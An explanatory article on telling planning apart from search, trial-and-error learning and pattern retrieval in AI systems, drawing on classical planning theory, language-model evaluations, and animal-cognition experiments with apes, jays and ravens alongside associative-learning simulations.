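# How to test whether AI systems plan rather than search or retrieve patterns

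## Planning, search and pattern retrieval as rival explanations

An AI system plans when it uses a model of its actions' consequences to choose, before acting, how to reach a goal. Programs have been built to do this since the 1960s, and we can tell that they plan by reading their code. But a neural network that solves puzzle games learns its procedure from training, as does a large language model (a network trained to continue text) that sets out the steps of a journey. The answers these systems give show which actions they chose, but not how they chose them.

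Psychologists met this difficulty long before computer scientists did. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace it to a dispute over rats in mazes in the first half of the twentieth century. Both camps agreed that the rats made fewer errors with experience. One thought the rats had formed a map of the maze, and the other thought reward had strengthened links between what a rat sensed and how it responded.

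A small maze is enough to show the problem. It has seven rooms. Corridors join room 1 to rooms 2 and 3, room 2 to room 4, room 3 to rooms 5 and 6, and room 6 to room 7, which contains the exit. Rooms 4 and 5 are dead ends. A system starts in room 1 and answers "3, 6, 7", which is correct and as short as possible. At least four processes could lie behind that answer:

- A planner consults a map, sees that the exit lies on the same side as room 3, works out where the corridors on that side lead, and has its route before it moves.
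- A blind searcher also works from the map, but has no idea which corridors are promising. It examines rooms 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, then 7, and returns the route by which it got there.
- A trial-and-error learner has no map. On earlier runs it walked into rooms 2 and 4, turned back, tried 3 and 5, turned back again and eventually found the exit. The answer is what remains once the wasted moves have dropped out.
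- A retriever has met many printed mazes with their solutions, and gives the answer that went with the ones most like this. It need not represent what any of the moves does.

One correct answer is not evidence for planning, search or pattern retrieval over the other two. A tester can distinguish them only by changing the conditions, and explaining how requires exact definitions of a few terms.

### The planning problem written out

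Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, build the standard problem from five components, which one can write as ⟨S, s₀, G, A, δ⟩:

- S is a finite set of states. A state describes the situation as far as the task is concerned; in the maze it is the room the system occupies.
- s₀ is the state at the start, here room 1.
- G is the set of goal states, here room 7 alone.
- A is the set of actions, such as "go to room 3".
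- δ is the transition function. It gives the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, so that s′ = δ(s, a).

In the maze, δ(1, go to 3) = 3, but δ(1, go to 7) has no value because no corridor joins rooms 1 and 7. The action "go to 7" is therefore not applicable in room 1. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ in which each action is applicable in the state produced by the earlier ones, and the last state belongs to G. This definition doesn't specify how the sequence must be found, so the retriever's "3, 6, 7" is a valid plan even though it was produced without planning.

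Aiello and Georgievski's example shows why the order of actions matters. A person is inside a locked house without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three yes-or-no facts (inside or outside, keys or no keys, locked or open) give 2³ = 8 possible states. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. The person cannot unlock the door before getting the keys, so a planner has to track how each action changes what is possible next. A system trained on many descriptions of people leaving houses could produce the same three steps by repeating a familiar pattern.

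Most problems have too many states to list. Planners therefore describe a state as a set of facts and give each action its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. An action applies in state s when its preconditions hold there, and the next state is (s ∪ added facts) \ deleted facts. This notation derives from STRIPS, a 1971 planner from the Stanford Research Institute for a robot named Shakey. The notation is compact even when the problem is enormous. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible loading actions alone for a problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

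A task's transition function determines which state follows from an action in a given state. A system's world model is whatever the system contains that predicts that next state. If the world model is wrong, the system will fail even if it plans carefully. Failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that a system does not plan, just as success is weak evidence that it does.

Classical planning, the basic version of the problem, also assumes that the planner can see the whole state, that each action has one definite result, and that nothing else changes the world. These conditions are unrealistic but useful for testing. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on such problems because the system already has every relevant fact and only has to work out which actions to take.

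### Whether planning is search

The branch of AI that formally defined planning usually treats it as a kind of search, so "planning rather than search" is an odd phrase there. Nau (2004), in *State-Space Planning*, tells students that "nearly all planning procedures are search procedures". If states are points and actions are links between them, a plan is a path. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) adds that a known start and a known goal make it advantageous to look for that path directly, working forward from the start, backward from the goal, or from both ends. According to Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, most classical planners still use some form of guided search. By this usage, the blind searcher in the maze is also planning, though inefficiently.

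People who contrast planning with search usually have a particular kind of search in mind, sometimes trial and error in the world. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) distinguishes real-time search, in which an agent looks for the goal by moving through its environment, from best-first search in a known model, which repeatedly extends the most promising state found so far. Best-first search is more systematic and isn't trapped by dead ends. The difference is large in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. Pushing a box into the wrong corner permanently ruins a real attempt, but in a model it wastes only a little computation.

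At other times the complaint is about brute enumeration, and the contrast is between guided and blind search. *Planning 2*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives the example of moving all the cargo at one airport to another, when there are ten airports, each with five planes and twenty pieces of cargo. A person sees at once that the twenty pieces can be loaded onto one plane, flown over and unloaded, which takes 41 actions. But at least 450 actions are possible in every state, so there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ sequences of that length, too many for any computer to enumerate.

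A planner keeps its search manageable by using a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes a common way to compute one, which is to solve an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete any, and use the length of that solution as the estimate. The planner can do this in a domain that is new to it because the estimate comes from the problem's description, not from experience with similar problems.

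Whether search is guided or blind affects how well a system plans, not whether it plans, because both kinds of search work out consequences before acting. The difference still matters for a test, since blind search on a fast computer will solve any small maze, and that success is a poor guide to what the system would do with the cargo.

Weld and Fox, in lecture slides from the University of Washington, use "planning" more narrowly, for systems that hold states, goals and actions as logical formulas they can inspect. They call the rest problem-solving. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude most neural networks before any testing, so it is not much help here.

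A harder disagreement is over whether to define planning by its mechanism or its effects. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, observe that many definitions require an explicit look-ahead with a model. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned from examples to imitate such a look-ahead almost perfectly. They prefer to judge by behaviour, and expect a planner to cope with a vast range of new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute.

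The argument for the first mark is that a puzzle has so many possible layouts that a simple mapping from positions to moves is unlikely to be accurate on all of them, while a system that computes each answer afresh does not have this problem. That seems right, but it only makes good behaviour a reason to suspect planning, and the definition used here is about the process that produces the behaviour. The system must have a model of consequences, and that model must influence its choice. The model may be implicit, with no separate part of the network set aside for it, and the planning may take place in hidden activity or in written output, a distinction that *What's the plan?* (2026) draws for language models.

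Different tests distinguish between different explanations. Problems that a system cannot have memorised help separate planning from retrieval, and scores on first attempts, with no feedback, help separate it from trial and error in the world. The text that a language model writes before its answer can show whether it compares alternatives, and whether the comparison is guided or blind. Changing the goal or map after learning helps distinguish the use of a model of consequences from habits built up by reward. Behavioural tests leave open which mechanism produces the behaviour, and studies of a network's internal activity address that question.

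### Approximate retrieval as a hypothesis

For language models, the most developed rival to the planning explanation comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that these models perform "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, so it can produce a sequence that nobody ever wrote down. Testers therefore cannot rule out retrieval by showing that an answer is absent from the training data.

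Kambhampati argues that solving a planning task takes both knowledge of the domain (the actions, their preconditions and effects, and recipes that worked before) and the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that will run without undoing what other steps need. He grants that language models are rich sources of the knowledge but doubts that they can assemble it into a working plan. An outline for a wedding, for example, can look complete to a reader who never has to carry it out. He thinks many published successes come from tasks in which the steps hardly interfere with one another, or in which a person corrects the draft through repeated prompts and so does the assembly for the model.

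The retrieval hypothesis has to be testable, and it isn't if any success can count as recombining old pieces. Kambhampati proposes renaming the objects and actions in a problem while keeping its structure. Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, but it removes the cues that retrieval relies on. As the retrieval hypothesis predicts, GPT-4's score collapsed on renamed versions of Blocksworld, a standard problem about stacking blocks. Kambhampati also warns that if further training on solved planning problems raises a model's scores, it has only turned the task into one of memory. Guez and colleagues would be more willing to credit such a model with planning if it then handled layouts very different from those in its training. They and Kambhampati disagree less about what to measure than about what a good result would show.

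The hypothesis is about particular systems, and its proponents have revised it for newer ones, so a verdict on the language models of 2023 does not carry over to those of 2026. Kambhampati also co-wrote *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, which examined OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before it answers. After o1-preview did far better than earlier models on ordinary problems, Valmeekam and colleagues described it as an approximate reasoner and kept "approximate retriever" for its predecessors. They made clear that their account of what happens inside o1 was speculation, because OpenAI had published little about it.

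More recent work suggests that "can it plan?" may be too coarse a question. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two underlying abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The first was judging which actions are possible now and what each would lead to. The second was judging which states are reachable and which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second, so a model can evidently understand single steps fairly well without being able to work out where many steps lead. The sample did not include the largest commercial systems, whose limits may differ.

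### Why one system can do both

A system can both retrieve and plan, which complicates every test. Hamm and Ajanovic's own method deliberately combines the two. A language model proposes next steps, drawing largely on its training, and predicts the state each would produce. A surrounding program stores the resulting tree, discards states that add nothing new and continues until a state meets the goal. Kambhampati recommends a related method in which a language model generates complete candidate plans and a separate, reliable checker accepts or rejects them. Both combined systems search, even if the language model alone only retrieves, so a tester has to decide whether to test the model or the whole system.

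The reverse mixture also occurs when a system stores the results of earlier planning. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* simulated prey animals with a habit-based controller. The researchers filled its memory with successful escape routes from a planning algorithm, and the controller chose among them according to how well they had worked. Each route was as good as the planner that made it, but once the animal started along one, it followed it to the end wherever the predator went.

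Brains seem to limit calculation in the same way. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from the view that exhaustive calculation is slow, so people and animals use it selectively, for instance early in a new task, and otherwise reuse earlier results. Dolan and Dayan report an experiment with two successive choices in which a blend of planning and values stored from past reward best described people's behaviour, though individuals differed widely. For AI systems too, it often makes sense to ask how much each process contributes to a given success.

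### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for pure cases, and a mixed system should fall between the columns. They assume that the tester shows the system the new goal or map and allows no further training. In the seven-room maze, a changed goal could mean moving the exit to room 4, which makes "2, 4" the correct answer. A changed map could mean closing the corridor between rooms 3 and 6 and opening one between 4 and 7, which makes "2, 4, 7" correct instead of the old answer. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses similar reasoning. Its participants never saw the same map twice, so learned values, which take a long learning phase to build, were unlikely to explain their success.

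| Test | Guided planner | Blind searcher | Trial-and-error learner | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | Succeeds wherever its world model holds, whether or not the problem looks familiar | Succeeds on small problems; fails as the options multiply | Begins near chance and improves with practice | Succeeds where the problem resembles old ones; fails as the resemblance fades, even at equal difficulty |
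| First attempts | Mostly correct | Correct on small problems, after much computation | Mostly wrong | Correct on familiar problems only |
| Changed goal | Switches to the new route at once | Switches after a fresh search | Repeats the old route until it stops paying | Gives the old route, or a stock answer for the new goal if it has one |
| Changed map | Reroutes at once | Reroutes after a fresh search | Walks into the closed corridor and relearns | Gives the answer that fitted the original map |
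| Extra computing time | Helps, most of all on hard problems | Helps, but each added step multiplies the cost | No help without further attempts | Little help |
| Internal activity | Predicted future states that affect the choice; altering them alters the route | Many candidate routes, including poor ones, in no useful order | Strengths of the actions available now, with no future states | Possibly the later steps of a recalled answer, but no predicted consequences behind them |

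## What animal researchers accept as evidence of planning

An ape that carries a tool to the place where it will need one may have foreseen the need, or it may be repeating something that reward has taught it. Nobody can ask the ape, so researchers look for conditions in which habit alone should fail. Five criteria have come out of this work, and each targets a different alternative to planning:

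- The problem is new to the animal. Otherwise it may be remembering a solution, or using one that evolution has built into its species.
- The animal succeeds on the first trial. From the second trial on, it may simply be repeating whatever paid off before.
- Its performance does not improve gradually. A slow climb suggests that reward is strengthening the response a little at a time.
- It acts where it cannot see the problem. The sight of a familiar apparatus can set off a trained response without any regard to the future.
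- It acts for a need that it does not feel at the time. Otherwise present hunger could explain why it picks up a tool for getting food.

Meeting all five in one experiment is hard, and researchers still disagree about the experiments that come close. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, saw no consensus after two decades of research. None of the five concerns the number of steps an animal performs. Crows can use several tools in a row to reach food, but Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, point out that several mechanisms could produce such a sequence.

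### Why researchers disagree about insight

The oldest criteria go back to Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology. Shupe (2024) recounts his best-known experiment in *The irreconcilability of insight*. Köhler hung bananas out of chimpanzees' reach and gave them objects such as boxes and sticks. After a period of doing nothing, the chimpanzees suddenly stacked the boxes and climbed up to the fruit. Edward Thorndike had explained animal problem-solving by trial and error, but these animals seemed to have the whole solution before they started. Köhler called this insight. In 1956 William Thorpe defined it as "the sudden production of a new adaptive response not arrived at by trial behavior", which is still the definition animal researchers use most.

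Norman Maier, who worked with rats in the 1920s, looked more specifically for animals that could combine two past experiences that had never occurred together, for example by taking a new shortcut through a maze. This is closer to planning as defined here, because a rat that joins two known stretches into a route it has never run needs some representation of where each leads.

Sudden solutions turned out to be easier to produce than Köhler's account suggests. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues got pigeons to solve a similar box problem by associative learning alone, and the birds' behaviour looked much like the chimpanzees'. Nathan Emery, a researcher on bird cognition, objects that this was never insight, because the birds relied on training and could already peck and push. But an observer who saw only the final performance would not have known about the training, so whether behaviour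 looks like insight depends partly on how much the observer knows about the animal's past.

Some tasks also reward an animal before it reaches the goal. In many studies of insight in birds, food hangs from a perch on a string, and the bird has to pull it up in several stages, holding each loop with its foot. Each pull brings the food closer, which may be enough to make the bird pull again. So even a bird that succeeds quickly, and seems to understand the arrangement, could be solving the task one step at a time.

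Shupe thinks some results hold up against these objections. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rooks have raised a floating reward in a deep, narrow container by adding water or dropping in stones, often in their first session and after direct attempts failed. Researchers also know a good deal about some of these animals' past experience. Sceptics reply that rooks may keep dropping stones because they see the reward rise.

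Shupe's main complaint is that "insight" means different things in studies of people and studies of animals. Psychologists who study people rely heavily on what their subjects report, typically a feeling of being stuck, a new way of seeing the problem, and an "aha" when the answer comes to them. Animals cannot report any of this, so researchers define animal insight mostly by the absence of associative learning. Yet some psychologists now think that human insight may itself come from fast, unconscious association.

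Thorpe's definition also covers cases that nobody would call insight in a person. Shupe imagines someone whose back injury keeps them from reaching a box of pancake mix on a high shelf. They think about what would help, fetch a chair, climb onto it and knock the box down with a cane. They do this smoothly on their first try, but they were never stuck and had no "aha" moment. Shupe recommends describing many of the animal results as means-end reasoning, which is working out what to do to get something.

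This suggestion is helpful for anyone testing for planning, because the person with the pancake mix was planning whether or not it felt like anything. A sudden solution is evidence against visible trial and error, but it does not distinguish guided planning from blind search. An animal that tried out many options in its head would produce its answer as abruptly as one that went straight to the right option. Critics of insight research have long complained that it confuses insight with mental trial and error.

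### Future needs and the spoon test

Köhler's chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach bananas they already wanted. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which draws on the work of the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, holds that other animals can pursue what they want now, but only humans can anticipate a need they do not currently have and act for it. An animal that prepared flexibly for a hunger it didn't yet feel would be a counterexample. A squirrel that buries nuts doesn't qualify, because it may bury them by instinct, with no idea of winter.

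Endel Tulving, a psychologist known for his work on memory, made the related claim that only humans have "mental time travel", the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. In 2005 he proposed a way to test this, called the spoon test. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) reviews it. The test comes from an Estonian children's story in which a girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, but every guest needs a spoon and she has not brought one. The next night she goes to bed holding a spoon. An animal passes the test if it takes a tool now for a problem it will meet later and somewhere else. Tulving accepted that a clear pass would refute his claim.

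Mental time travel, as Tulving meant it, includes consciously experiencing the remembered or imagined event. Davies and Clayton (2024) note in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* that this may be impossible to establish in animals, because there is no widely accepted non-linguistic sign of consciousness. Planning is easier to test for, because it requires only that a model of consequences guides the choice.

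Tests on children suggest that failure on a spoon test can be a failure of memory. In one experiment that Scarf and colleagues describe, children learned to open a box with a key that fitted its triangular or cross-shaped keyhole. The experimenter secretly swapped the key for a broken one, showed the children that it no longer worked, and took them to another room for 15 minutes. The children then chose one of four keys to take back to the box. Among four-year-olds, 65% chose the right key, compared with only 29% of three-year-olds, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, three-year-olds did steadily worse as the wait before choosing grew from nothing to 30 minutes, which suggests that they failed partly because they forgot the problem.

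Another worry, which Ayson and Atance (2024) raise in *Children's mental time travel into the future*, is that experimenters ask children to choose something, which tells them that the choice matters, whereas the girl in the story thinks of the spoon unprompted. When ten mothers recorded their children's spontaneous remarks and actions about the future for a week, only 11 of 215 were actions. The study was small, and mothers may notice remarks more easily than actions, but it suggests that choosing the right key when asked is quite different from preparing for the future unprompted.

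### Apes that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, ran the first spoon test on apes and published it as *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the fruit and offered the apes suitable and unsuitable tools. The apes moved to a waiting room, the researchers cleared away whatever they left behind, and an hour later the apes could return to the apparatus, which was now open. To succeed, an ape had to choose a suitable tool, carry it to the waiting room, keep it for an hour and bring it back.

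A second experiment lengthened the wait to 14 hours, and the apes still saved suitable tools more often than the baseline. A third used a hook and kept the apparatus out of sight while the apes chose, to address the possibility that seeing it prompted the choice. In a fourth, the apes earned a reward for bringing the tool back but had nothing to use it on. Apes that carried tools only because carrying had been rewarded should have done well in this test. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the four apes never brought the tool and the other two seldom did.

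The averages conceal large differences between apes. Scarf and colleagues list trial-by-trial results for six apes, each tested 16 times at the one-hour delay. Dokana, an orangutan, succeeded on 15 trials, and Joey, a bonobo, on two. Scarf and colleagues put the chance level at about 13%, multiplying a one-in-four chance of choosing a suitable tool by a one-in-two chance of carrying it back. Three of the six apes did reliably better than chance after a correction for the number of animals tested.

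Other studies are just as mixed. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan learned to suck fruit soup from an apparatus through a hose, and then, out of sight of the apparatus, chose and saved the hose on 79% to 86% of trials. They did about as well when one of the options was a grape they could eat immediately. But in another laboratory, only three of ten chimpanzees succeeded even once in 17 trials. Six macaques never succeeded, even with a delay of only five minutes. Scarf and colleagues conclude that some apes can plan in this way but many do not, which is a good reason to report results by individual rather than by species. None of these experiments tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because an ape that will want fruit or juice in an hour probably also wants it now.

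### Jays that store food

Jays hide food and come back for it later, which lets researchers separate what a bird wants now from what it will want then. Scrub jays have the memory that planning for future wants would need. Davies and Clayton describe experiments in which the birds remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, and took into account that insect larvae spoil while nuts keep.

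In 2007 Raby and colleagues taught scrub jays that they would get breakfast in one room but wake up hungry in the other. When the birds could store food in both rooms one evening, they put more in the room without breakfast. When each room served a different food in the morning, they stored in each room the food it lacked. The birds had not been able to practise, so reward for earlier storing cannot explain the result. But a simple tendency to put food where there is little of that food could explain it, without the bird thinking about the morning.

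The scrub jay finding did not replicate in a related species. In 2021, Martin and colleagues used the same kind of procedure with Canada jays, which also depend on stored food, and the birds stored more where food was usually available. The two species may store food differently, or the scrub jay result may be fragile. Either way, it is hard to treat storing food where it will be scarce as a general sign of foresight.

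Experiments on appetite test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. A bird that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but will still eat others, and it would normally store the food it currently wants. Researchers can make this a mistake by filling the bird up on that food just before it gets its stores back. Correia and colleagues found in 2007 that scrub jays could store the food they would want later instead of the one they wanted at the time. Cheke and Clayton found something similar in Eurasian jays in 2012. The birds could learn what they would want later only by going through the routine, so this design cannot also test whether they succeed on the first trial.

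### Ravens that save stones and tokens

Critics of the jay studies argued that the birds' skill might be limited to storing food, which they evolved to do. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on tool use and bartering, for which they have no natural preparation. Wild ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter.

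Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, they had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size released food from an apparatus, and then found that other objects did not work. The next day, the researchers showed them the apparatus with no stone available, then removed the apparatus while they watched. An hour later, in a different place, each bird chose from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The researchers brought the apparatus back after another 15 minutes. In the bartering task, the birds had 35 trials in which they exchanged a bottle cap, used as a token, for food. Later, a different person offered them trays from which they chose tokens, and the person who bartered appeared after 15 minutes.

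Random choice would have been right 25% of the time. The ravens chose and used the stone on an average of about 11 of 14 trials. This average includes one bird that worked out on the ninth trial how to open the apparatus without the stone. The ravens picked the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged more than three quarters of those tokens. After a 17-hour overnight delay, they succeeded on 89% of the tool trials and 96% of the bartering trials, though each bird had only six trials per task.

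In another experiment, the tray also held a small piece of food that the birds could eat straight away, which lowered the chance level to 20%. They still chose the stone or the token on nearly three quarters of trials, giving up the food for a better reward 15 minutes later. When the better reward was available almost at once, they chose the stone or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the birds had merely come to like these objects, the delay would have made no difference. But the change may have other causes. In the short-delay experiment, the birds walked past the apparatus or the person just before they chose, which may have reminded them of the reward. This experiment also came last, as Lind (2018) points out in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, so the birds had had the most practice by then.

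### What first trials and novelty can show

Kabadayi and Osvath place most weight on first trials, because a bird cannot yet have formed a habit during the test. Five birds had eight first trials, since three birds did both tasks. They chose the useful object in all eight and then used it in six. If each bird had picked at random on its first task, the chance of all five choosing correctly would have been about one in a thousand.

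However, each raven had already received food for using the stone or the token and nothing for using the other objects, so a bird that took whatever it associated with food would also have chosen correctly on the first trial. First-trial success therefore rules out learning during the test but not during the earlier training. Lind's simulations show that associative learning can produce much of what the ravens and apes did.

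First trials also yield very little data, because each animal has only one per problem. Of the six apes that Scarf and colleagues list, three succeeded on the first trial. Whether that is impressive depends on the chance level. If each ape had a 13% chance of succeeding by luck, three or more would succeed only about 3% of the time. But an ape that always kept whatever tool it picked up would succeed 25% of the time, which raises the 3% to about 17%. Nobody knows which chance level is right. One of the three, Joey, failed the next 11 trials in a row, so a single success may be luck.

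Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis hold that only single trials can demonstrate mental time travel, since repetition allows associative learning. Scarf and colleagues reply that this is unrealistic, because nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen, and an animal may need a few trials to learn that the apparatus will be there when it returns. Kuno, a bonobo, failed six times and then succeeded on seven of the remaining ten trials. Kuno may have formed a habit, or may have begun to plan after learning the routine. Gradual improvement is therefore weaker evidence against planning than it first appears, since a planner also does better as its world model improves.

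Scarf and colleagues add that learning should have made the apes more alike, and that picking up a tool should have lost its appeal because no reward followed immediately. These arguments are not decisive, because animals can differ in how they learn and in what they have experienced, and learned value can pass back from a reward to the events that lead up to it.

Novelty is difficult to judge for another reason. Emery's reading of Thorpe requires an action that the animal has not performed before but has built from similar, untrained behaviour, and it doesn't specify how similar is too similar. Ravens that put a stone in an apparatus are doing what they learned in training, and the only new part is that they must choose the stone earlier and in another place. Whether that is new enough depends on what else the bird has done, and there may be no record of this for an animal that has lived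 in a zoo or the wild for years.

### Which criteria carry over to AI systems

Tests of AI systems also need problems that are new to the system, and for some systems this is easier to ensure than it is for animals. Researchers who train a small network on computer-generated puzzles can keep a complete record of what it has seen and generate puzzles it hasn't. A large language model is more like a zoo animal with an unknown past, because companies rarely publish the training data, which includes a large share of the text on the internet. Even if a problem is absent from that data, the model could solve it by approximate retrieval. The objection to the jay studies also applies, because millions of games of one puzzle may give a network a routine for that puzzle, much as evolution may have given jays a routine for storing food.

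Of the criteria used with animals, success on the first trial is the one that best applies to AI systems. A raven can have only one first trial on a given problem, but a tester can clear an AI system's memory of previous attempts and give it a thousand different problems, each for the first time. The tester can also explain the rules to a language model, which makes early failures less likely to result from not knowing them. As with the ravens, though, success on a first trial may still come from something learned in training.

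The absence of gradual improvement is much less useful for AI systems. Many of them do not change during a test unless earlier attempts stay in their input or memory, so we would expect flat performance whether or not they plan. Improvement matters only when the system has access to the results of its earlier attempts, and even then it could come from a better understanding of the task.

The requirement to act away from the cues of the problem can be only partly reproduced with AI systems. A language model's instructions usually state the goal and the situation together, so the cues are present when it responds. A tester could come closer to the spoon test with a system that acts over many steps in a simulated world, by offering it a choice of objects well before it reaches the problem that one of them solves. The tester would have to avoid asking which object will be needed, for the reason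 Ayson and Atance give about children. The objects would also have to be ones not usually used for that problem, because a model trained on thousands of packing lists may choose an umbrella without predicting whether it will rain.

The criterion of acting for a need not felt now has no obvious counterpart in current AI systems, because they have no hunger that rises and falls. A system told to prepare for a goal that will apply tomorrow is following an instruction it has today. For a robot that charges its battery before a long journey, the battery level is just another fact about the situation to take into account. Testers lose little by dropping this criterion, because it addresses whether animals can see beyond their present wants, which planning does not require. A hungry rat that works out a new route to food is planning, even though it wants the food now.

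## How learning without foresight can pass the same tests

An animal that learned during training which objects lead to food may pass a planning test on the first trial without foresight. Lind tested how far this explanation can go by programming a learner with no foresight and running it through simulations of the ape and raven experiments.

### Two values and a choice rule

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda introduced this learner in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016), which analyses when associative learning can produce efficient sequences of behaviour. The learner stores an estimated value, v(S→B), for responding to stimulus S with behaviour B, such as using a stone on the apparatus, and a learned value, w(S), for the stimulus itself. Some stimuli, such as food, also have a fixed, inborn value, u(S).

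When the learner meets stimulus S, performs behaviour B and then faces stimulus S′, it updates both numbers:

- Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]
- Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each number moves towards its target. The target is the same in both rules: the total value of whatever came next. To choose, the learner compares the behaviours open to it:

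P(B in S) = exp(β × v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β × v(S→B′))

The sum runs over every behaviour B′ available in S. If β is 0, the learner chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest value.

The second update rule produces behaviour that looks like foresight. A stimulus that regularly comes before food gains value, and can then reward whatever behaviour led to it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Lind gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food, and learns to do things that produce only the click. Similarly, once the apparatus has value, it can reward taking the tool that leads to it.

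The learner never stores which stimulus follows which, so it has no world model and cannot plan, even though its choices bring a later reward. Yet Lind points out that it satisfies a definition of flexible planning that Osvath and Kabadayi proposed after the raven study. The definition requires only that an animal make decisions about futures it cannot currently sense, in a domain for which evolution has not prepared it. This is too weak for testing whether a system plans, because a learner without a world model can satisfy it.

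### From the food back to the stone

To see how the value spreads, suppose that α is 0.1, β is 1, the food is worth 10 and every learned value starts at 0. In each training trial, a bird sees the stone, takes it, encounters the apparatus, uses the stone and gets the food.

On the first trial, the apparatus's value rises by 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1. On the second, it rises by 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, to 1.9. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value after n trials is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Lind counts at least eight trials for the ravens' tool task, and after eight the value is about 5.7.

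The stone's value lags because it depends on the value of the apparatus. On the first trial the apparatus still has a value of 0, so the stone gains nothing. On the second the stone gains 0.1, and after eight trials both the stone and the act of taking it are worth about 1.9. If the bird now chooses between the stone and three objects worth 0, the probability that it takes the stone is exp(1.9) / (exp(1.9) + 3), or a little over two thirds. Random choice would give 25%. The learner shows this preference the first time it sees the tray, with the apparatus out of sight and before the test has rewarded it for anything.

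More training has a large effect. The ravens had 35 trials with the token. After that many trials, the same calculation gives a value of about 8.8, which makes the correct choice almost certain. This fits the real ravens' near-perfect record.

The wait between choosing and using the object makes little difference to this learner, because it stores the values it has learned in long-term memory. Lind notes that a raven trained to hand over tokens does not forget how to do it by the next day. An animal that has learned to value the token can therefore pass a test with a 17-hour delay without foresight, just by keeping the token.

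### How closely the simulations matched

Lind simulated 500 subjects with a learning rate of 0.2, setting the main reward at 6 and the small immediate food reward at 2. The subjects began with no preferences and went through the training and tests in the same order as the real animals.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns of the real experiments, including the ravens' advantage over the apes. Lind traces this advantage to the ravens' longer training and their time with the useless objects, which taught them that those objects never led to food. The simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse in the third, when the useful tool changed. The simulated ravens also passed up the small food reward because the stone and the token had become worth more to them than the snack, so learned value could explain what looked like self-control.

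Some of the simulated results did not match the real animals' behavior. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones in the stone task, perhaps because the real birds had grown up handling objects and working with people. The small food reward tempted the real birds more than the simulated ones in the token task. The worst mismatch was in the apes' fourth experiment, the control in which they had nothing to use the tool on. The real apes brought a tool 2 times out of 16, less often than the simulated ones did.

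Lind suggests that the link between tool and food was less clear in that experiment, and that penalising the behaviour more heavily in the model would narrow the gap. Both points are reasonable, but an explanation that can be adjusted after each result that doesn't fit is hard to refute. The simulations show that association could have produced most of the behaviour, but not that it did.

Whether the results seem to require planning depends on which alternative explanation researchers consider. When Lind removed the second update rule, the learner failed. Because the apparatus is not food, taking the stone never gained value, and the learner increasingly took the small food reward instead. Researchers who consider only this simpler kind of association will correctly reject it, but may then conclude too soon that the animal plans.

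Lind's model did not include hunger, so it could not account for the jays that store food. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a learner that can. It has a separate hunger for each kind of food and remembers what it stored, where, and how long ago. If it returns to a site and finds the food gone or spoiled, it becomes less likely to store food there. Being hungry near a site slowly makes it more likely to store food there, which helps explain experiments in which the birds had no chance to recover food during training.

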